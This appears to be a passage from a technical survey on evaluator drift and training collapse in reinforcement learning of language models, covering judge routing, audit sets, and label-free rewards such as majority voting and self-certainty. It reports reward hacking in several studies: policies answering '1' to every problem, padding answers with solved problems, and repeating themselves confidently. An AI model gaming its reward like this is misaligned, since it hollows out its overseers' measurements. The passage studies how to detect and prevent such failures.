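The next scheduled revision raised the error to 1.33, and only the one after that lowered it to 0.44. The error probably rose because candidate prompts were compared on the previous round's examples, which all came from before the change. A developer who recalibrates an evaluator mid-run should use the newest responses to choose between versions.

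Revising the prompt when errors rise can work better than revising it on a schedule. Kleinkop and colleagues triggered a revision whenever the average error over the last 20 rated items reached 0.4. In a similar test, the revised-rubric method had an overall error of 0.47 with this trigger, compared with 0.53 on the schedule. The trigger led to more revisions, and every item had a human rating, which would rarely be the case in a training run.

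### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger annotator

If an evaluator can tell when a response is unfamiliar, a developer can consult a stronger judge only for those responses. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* trains an 8-billion-parameter preference model that reads two responses together and outputs a predicted score difference and an uncertainty. The uncertainty grows as a pair gets further from the 6,766 pairs the model trained on. It is separate from how close the model predicts the two responses are in quality, because a stronger judge can help with an unfamiliar pair but not with two equally good responses.

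The method compares responses in pairs because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. If several reward models give a single response different scores, the differences may reflect uncertainty or just different zero points.

During training, each pair in a group goes through these steps:

1. The preference model compares the two responses in both orders, and the method averages the results.
2. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the predicted difference stands.
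3. Otherwise DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, picks a winner or declares a tie. A win becomes a large fixed difference, $\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon$, and a tie becomes zero.
4. RLOO averages each response's differences from the others to get its advantage.

$\epsilon$ determines how much weight the stronger annotator's judgments carry. A win counts as 4.6 points with $\epsilon=0.01$ and 6.9 points with $\epsilon=0.001$. If the preference model's typical difference is 1 point, a few routed pairs can dominate a group, so the two sources need a common scale.

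On stored test pairs, choosing the uncertain ones clearly beat sending the same number at random. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Test | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
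| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Uncertain pairs take longer to judge, so the number of calls alone understates the time required. Sending 24.1% of the RewardBench pairs to the judge took 540 seconds when the pairs were selected for uncertainty and 361 seconds when they were selected at random.

The effect on trained policies was much smaller. A Llama 3.1 policy scored 28.1 on Arena-Hard without routing, 29.8 with 18.3% of pairs routed by uncertainty, and 28.5 with a similar share routed at random. Routing about 6% of pairs at random gave 26.5, lower than no routing. A better annotator should not have made the policy worse, so differences of a point or two are probably within the variation between runs.

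Routing also depends on how good the cheap evaluator is. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested routing cases from fast models, which answer without writing out any reasoning, to Claude Opus. With a strong, well-calibrated model called Jev, sending 10% of cases to Opus gave 90.7% accuracy on one benchmark, at 15% of the cost of using Opus alone, which got 91.7%. A weaker 4-billion-parameter model had to send 80% of cases to Opus to get within a percentage point of Opus's accuracy.

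In online training with a fixed threshold, more pairs cross the threshold as the policy moves away from the evaluator's training data. A rising share of routed pairs is therefore an early sign of drift that takes almost no extra work to track. Routing more pairs also costs more. A developer who caps the number of calls should still record how many pairs cross the threshold.

### A monitoring routine

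A fixed audit set can detect shifts in the evaluator's scores. Before training, developers can save a few hundred prompts with several responses each, then rescore them whenever the evaluator changes, including when its instructions are edited or an outside service changes its annotator's version. Because the responses stay the same, any difference in scores comes from the evaluator. Developers can record the mean, the standard deviation and the share of same-prompt pairs whose order has flipped. The mean and standard deviation can be used to rescale the scores, but someone needs to read the flipped pairs because rescaling can't correct them.

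**A fresh labelled sample can help detect drift.** Each drift check should also compare the evaluator's scores with labels from answer keys, people or a stronger annotator on the policy's current responses. Expected calibration error (ECE) needs many labels, because a perfectly calibrated evaluator with scores spread evenly over ten bins would still show an ECE of about 0.10 on 100 answers and 0.03 on 1,000 by chance. The difference between the average score and the actual accuracy is steadier, with a standard error of about 0.04 on 100 answers, and its sign shows whether the evaluator has become too generous.

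The sample should include extra high-scoring responses, analysed separately. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) takes this approach when training a model to propose improvements to other models. Between stretches of reinforcement learning, it carries out some of the highly rated proposals and gives the evaluator the real results as examples. The evaluator stays fixed within each stretch, so scores from the same stretch remain comparable. It also helps to check whether confident wording earns higher scores at the same accuracy, since *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026) cites evidence that reward models used with PPO have this bias.

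**One evaluator should stay out of training.** It should come from a different model family and should not have labelled the reward model's training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* collected comparisons between the current policy and the starting model at a constant rate, which gives a win rate against the same baseline throughout training. But Liu and colleagues' policy got undeservedly high scores from a judge it had never trained against, so someone also has to read the responses. In their runs, the gold-standard score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped, and a jump like that is a good time to start reading.

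| What the developer sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Audit scores move, but their order holds | Score shift | Rescale on the audit set, and mark the change on the training curve |
| Fresh responses score too high or too low, but in the right order | Miscalibration | Refit the two calibration numbers on about 100 current answers |
| Fresh responses are in the wrong order more often | Drift, or responses that have become harder to tell apart | Test a retrained reward model on the same pairs |
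| More ties or uniform groups | A scale that is too coarse, or prompts that are too easy or too hard | Try finer ratings or comparisons, and change the prompts |
| The training score rises while the outside evaluator's score falls | Overoptimisation | Stop, and return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Every score rises suddenly | A real advance, or a trick that works on several evaluators | Read the responses before continuing |

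## Training collapse and its causes

A training run collapses when the policy's accuracy falls sharply and doesn't recover. The reward often keeps rising, as in other cases of overoptimisation. The risk is especially high when the policy labels its own responses, since every change in the policy also changes the labels.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) introduced self-labelling to preference training. The model judges its own responses, is trained on the resulting pairs with DPO, and then produces the pairs for the next round. The labels stay fixed within a round. Later methods update them at every training step, and two experiments from 2025 seem to give conflicting evidence about whether that is safe.

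### Rewarding agreement with the majority

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a policy for agreeing with itself, without using the correct answers. For each maths problem, the policy wrote 32 solutions, and the most common final answer became the label. A solution got a reward of 1 if its answer matched the label and 0 if it didn't, and RLOO used these rewards to update the policy.

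They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model on three sets of problems. With 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, and with 919 past AIME problems, accuracy on new competition problems rose about as much as it did in training with correct answers. With the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the final accuracy from training with correct answers, and then collapsed. The reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped as accuracy began to fall. After 1,200 updates, the model was responding to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer "1".

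This behaviour earns the highest possible reward. If all 32 solutions give the same answer, they all match the majority.

Shafayat and colleagues then had the starting model vote once on every problem, stored the winning answers and trained against them. Training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy. They conclude that updating the labels during training may bring little benefit and can cause instability.

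### How a wrong majority reinforces itself

Suppose a problem has two plausible answers, 12 and 15, and 15 is right. The policy answers 12 with probability $q = 0.6$. If it votes with three solutions, 12 wins 64.8% of the time. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the average effect of one update on the log-odds of such an answer:

$$\Delta z = \eta\, q(1-q)(2q-1),$$

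where $\eta$ is the step size. The change is positive whenever $q$ is above one half, so the leading answer gains ground whether it is right or wrong. The table follows the example with a step size of 5, which is large but makes the pattern easy to see.

| Updates on this problem | Probability of answering 12 | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 66% | 34% | 0.77 |
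| 2 | 73% | 27% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 81% | 19% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 87% | 13% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 91% | 9% | 0.92 |

More votes don't help, because they would make the wrong label more consistent. With 32 solutions, the answer 12 would win the first vote about 87% of the time.

GRPO behaves in the same way. When a group contains only two different answers, one of them right, a wrong label reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. Suppose five of eight solutions end in 12 and three end in 15, the correct answer. Majority voting gives the five an advantage of 0.77 and the three −1.29, while the correct label would give the five −0.77 and the three 1.29.

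A stored label wouldn't help on this problem. If the starting model's vote produced 12, the policy learns 12 with either stored labels or live voting. But stored labels do stop the policy from learning to give the same answer to every problem. If 2% of the stored answers are "1", a policy that always answers "1" gets an average reward of 0.02 from the stored labels, but 1 from live voting.

### Rewarding confidence

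Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, reported the opposite pattern. Their method, Intuitor, uses GRPO with the policy's confidence as the reward. For a response of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, they measure *self-certainty*:

$$-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_t(j)\big),$$

where $p_t(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. The score is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the probabilities become more uneven. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 90–10 split scores 0.51 and a 99–1 split scores 1.61.

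Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 7,500 MATH problems. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO with correct answers. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a code-generation test, rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO with correct answers produced no improvement.

One experiment compared two sources of the confidence score, called self-certainty. In one run, the current policy scored its own responses. In the other, a frozen copy of the starting model scored them. The run with the frozen scorer failed at around update 100, when the policy learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This raised the score because self-certainty is an average over tokens and the added text was predictable. Responses suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The run in which the current policy scored itself stayed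 stable.

### Reconciling the two results

One experiment froze a list of answers, and the other froze a function that scores any text. With the list, the policy earns a reward only when its final answer matches the one listed for that problem, and nothing it writes can change the listed answer. With the scoring function, the score depends on every token, so the policy can search an enormous range of texts for one that the function overrates.

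Neither study tested this explanation, so it is an inference. It fits the earlier results on frozen reward models, such as the counselling policy that learned to begin its replies with "Okay". It also implies that a live confidence score would not stay safe for long, because a policy can become more confident without solving more problems.

Later evidence supports that. Zhao and colleagues' main runs lasted only 58 updates, about one pass through the problems. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained for ten passes, and the policy rewarded for its own current confidence collapsed into confident repetition. Zhao and colleagues had seen a warning sign with their original settings, when a 7-billion-parameter policy using the live score increasingly went on to an unrelated problem after solving the one it was given, much like the policy that had exploited the frozen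 scorer. Training became stable after they simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more responses per problem.

| Reward | Source frozen at the starting model | Source updated with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority answer | Stable | Collapses, sooner on hard problems |
| Confidence in the response | Exploited near update 100 | Stable in short runs, collapses within ten passes |

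Either live reward can look safe from collapse in a short run. Zhao and colleagues also tried live majority voting as the reward on their 7,500 problems, and the resulting model did as well on MATH500 as one trained with correct answers.

Stored answers look safer for tasks with a short final answer. Summaries and advice have no single answer to store, so developers have to use a scoring function and watch for the model exploiting it.

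### Why the number of problems matters

According to Ding, Bingxiang He and colleagues found in 2026 that label-free training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but consistently led to reward hacking on 512 or more. This seems odd at first, because more training data usually makes a model more robust.

Ding's explanation starts from the fact that all problems share the policy's parameters. Some parameter changes affect one problem, while others push every answer in the same direction, for example toward "1". In a simplified model with $N$ problems and two possible answers, the log-odds of problem $i$ change at the rate

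$$\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) \;+\; \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F},$$

where $F = q(1-q)(2q-1)$ as above, $\overline F$ is its average over all problems, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared push. The first term makes the policy settle on an answer to each problem separately. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem comes up less often. The shared term doesn't shrink, so a larger dataset gives it more time to grow while the policy is still undecided.

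In Ding's simulations, collapse sets in at about

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big(0.096/F(a)\big)},$$

where $a$ is the size of the initial log-odds and 0.096 is the largest value $F$ can take. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a policy that gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, the formula gives about 510 problems, close to the 536 that Ding measured. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the formula's threshold to a quarter. If the policy starts out giving its preferred answer more than 79% of the time on every problem, it never collapses in this model, however many problems there are.

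Initial confidence may explain why the threshold varies so much. Shafayat and colleagues' run on 919 AIME problems lasted ten passes without collapsing, although the set has well over 512 problems. When they kept only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, training stayed stable for three passes and reached accuracy comparable to training on the whole set with correct answers. They could identify the easy problems without an answer key by choosing those on which the starting model's votes agreed most.

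Ding also trained a small Transformer to compare sums of digits. The network never collapsed under a design that removed the shared push, and it collapsed again when Ding added the push back. This is good evidence that the shared push causes collapse, but the theory doesn't reliably predict whether a particular run is safe. Predictions from the initial network matched the outcome in 71% of cases and usually underestimated the danger. One confident network that was safe according to the formula collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

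Ding tried to prevent collapse with a bonus for varied answers across each batch. The network stopped giving the same answer to every input, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers now followed a different pattern that was also unrelated to the task.

### Masking the answer

Ye and colleagues trace the collapse to the answer tokens, a small part of each response. Under majority voting, the KL divergence of these tokens rose sharply during training, while that of the reasoning tokens rose much more slowly. Training had increased agreement among the policy's answers in the quickest way, by making a popular answer more likely regardless of the reasoning before it.

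Outcome-masked GRPO (OM-GRPO) calculates rewards from the answers but removes the answer tokens from the update, so only the reasoning and the formatting around the answer can change the policy. It also replaces the all-or-nothing vote by rewarding each solution with the share of solutions that give the same answer. If five of eight solutions give one answer and three give another, the five get 0.625 each and the three get 0.375 each.

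This version stayed stable for ten passes, and removing only the mask brought the collapse back. With partial masking, training stayed stable when answer tokens kept a quarter of their usual weight, slowly got worse at half weight, and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of maths, code, instruction-following and general knowledge. For methods that collapsed late in training, Ye and colleagues used the best checkpoint, so the differences would be larger at the end of training.

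| Policy | Before training | Confidence | Majority vote | OM-GRPO | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.0 | 29.8 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.0 | 28.4 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.5 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

Part of the gain comes from better votes. OM-GRPO shows the policy two of its solutions at a time and prompts it for only a final answer, which turns 8 votes into 64. This raised the smallest model's score from 34.4 to 35.2 and increased the time per update from 54 to 75 seconds. Generating 64 full solutions instead took 272 seconds per update and left the score at 34.4. Independent samples from one policy tend to repeat its mistakes, as the example with 32 votes suggests.

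The mask can't correct a wrong majority. If most solutions wrongly arrive at 12, training still reinforces the reasoning that leads to 12. Masking is also hard to apply to open-ended tasks, where the response has no separate answer to mask.

### Buying true labels for selected problems

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested directly whether wrong labels cause the collapse. They trained Qwen3 models on DAPO with majority-vote labels, then repeated the training with the wrong labels masked out. The first version collapsed and the second stayed stable. In the version that collapsed, label accuracy declined steadily before the policy's performance dropped.

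A developer can't mask wrong labels without knowing which ones are wrong, but can pay to have some of them checked. Wang and colleagues estimate how much each check is worth by comparing the GRPO advantages under the true label, $A$, with those under the majority label, $\tilde A$:

$$\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2 .$$

In the example where five solutions say 12 and three say 15, this distance is 5.7. If 15 were also wrong, the correct label would give every solution an advantage of zero, and the distance would be 2.8. A true label is therefore most useful when the policy sometimes finds the right answer but gives a wrong one more often.

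Computing the distance requires the true label, so their method, CARE, predicts it. A small classifier uses the policy's hidden states, the spread of answers and the response lengths to estimate whether the majority answer is right. For problems where that answer looks unreliable, a second classifier estimates the distance. CARE gets true labels for the problems in this group with the largest predicted distances and drops the others. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, with true labels for at most 20% of problems.

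| Labels | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true, chosen by actual distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% true, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Buying labels for a random 20% of problems wasted money here because the other 80% still had unreliable labels. CARE even beat selection by the actual distance, which needs the whole answer key. This is probably because CARE drops doubtful problems instead of training on them. The 4-billion-parameter model did best when CARE kept the majority label for 25% of problems, bought labels for 20% and dropped the other 55%. For the other selection methods Wang and colleagues tested, training on the purchased labels alone worked better than adding majority-labelled problems.

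A developer with a small labelling budget should therefore spend some effort on deciding which problems to leave out.

### A separate judge can fail too

Using a separate model for scoring stops the policy from changing its own labels, but training can still collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) used a frozen 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge solutions from much smaller policies. The judge reads a solution and answers yes or no, and the reward is calculated from the probabilities of those two words. Their second evaluator was a reranker trained beforehand to pick the best of several solutions.

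Before training, Shen and colleagues checked both evaluators on pairs of right and wrong solutions to SVAMP, a set of school word problems. The judge scored the right solution higher in 93% of pairs and the reranker in 80.5%. They then trained two policies, with 125 and 350 million parameters, on a large set of unlabelled problems, using each evaluator separately. Three of the four runs collapsed, including one with the judge. The test pairs came from a policy that hadn't trained against either evaluator, so they couldn't show which of the evaluators' errors the policy would learn to exploit.

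None of the runs collapsed when half the training signal came from checking answers to labelled problems. The table shows accuracy on SVAMP.

| Training signal | 125M policy | 350M policy |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers only | 40.1 | 41.4 |
| Judge only | 44.5 | collapsed |
| Reranker only | collapsed | collapsed |
| Checked answers and judge | 47.0 | 41.8 |
| Checked answers and reranker | 42.8 | 43.2 |
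| All three | 44.3 | 46.6 |

Ye and colleagues found the same weakness in process reward models, which score individual steps of reasoning. These models were separate from the policy, but training on their scores without access to correct answers still collapsed quickly. Both results fit the explanation that a policy can learn to exploit errors in any frozen scoring function.

The share of checked answers can be small. On competition maths, Shen and colleagues gave them 10% of the weight, and a 600-million-parameter policy scored 16.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.5% with the judge alone and 10.7% with checked answers alone.

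How a developer combines the signals also affects accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the advantages from confidence and from correct answers, MATH500 accuracy was 63.2%, slightly below the 63.6% from correct answers alone. Training for one pass with confidence and then one with correct answers reached 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with correct answers. Ending with the reliable signal may correct bad behavior learned in the first pass, though the difference is only 14 problems out of 500.

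*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates the environments AI agents work in, such as terminals and search tools. The model's reinforcement learning stage also uses mixed rewards, combining rubric scores with rule-based rewards to make the simulation more accurate.

### Early signs and what to do

No study has tracked every warning sign in one run, so the order in the table is partly a matter of judgement. The best-supported step is the fall in label accuracy, which Wang and colleagues saw before performance dropped.

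| Order | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The starting model's votes are split on many problems | Begin with problems on which the votes agree, or store the starting model's answers |
| First | Majority labels become less accurate on a small set with known answers | Buy true labels for likely outvoted problems and drop other doubtful ones |
| Next | KL divergence rises much faster on answer tokens than on reasoning tokens | Mask the answer tokens |
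| At the peak | Accuracy on held-out problems stops rising and starts to fall | Stop, and keep the checkpoint from the peak |
| During collapse | The reward jumps and a batch contains fewer distinct answers, or responses suddenly grow longer | Read the responses, and return to the checkpoint from the peak |
| Last | The policy gives one answer to everything, or repeats itself | Discard everything after the peak |

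The overall KL divergence is a less reliable sign of collapse. It jumped during Shafayat and colleagues' collapse but stayed low in Ye and colleagues' majority-vote run, even when accuracy was near zero. An answer is often only a few tokens long, so averaging can hide a large change in it. A healthy variety of answers is also weak evidence against collapse, as Ding's network with the bonus showed. Suddenly shorter responses and falling entropy can have other causes, including the DPO instabilities that appear even with fresh responses.

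Accuracy on problems with known answers is the most useful measurement, and a small set is enough. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and could use them to find a stopping point close to the peak on every other test set. The standard error with that many problems is just under four percentage points, so a developer should look for a decline over several checks before stopping.

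Restarting from the peak with the same live labels would probably lead to the same collapse. For tasks with short answers, the simplest change is to label the problems once with the starting model and train on those labels. If some correct answers are available, mixing them in can help the policy improve on the starting model's mistakes.
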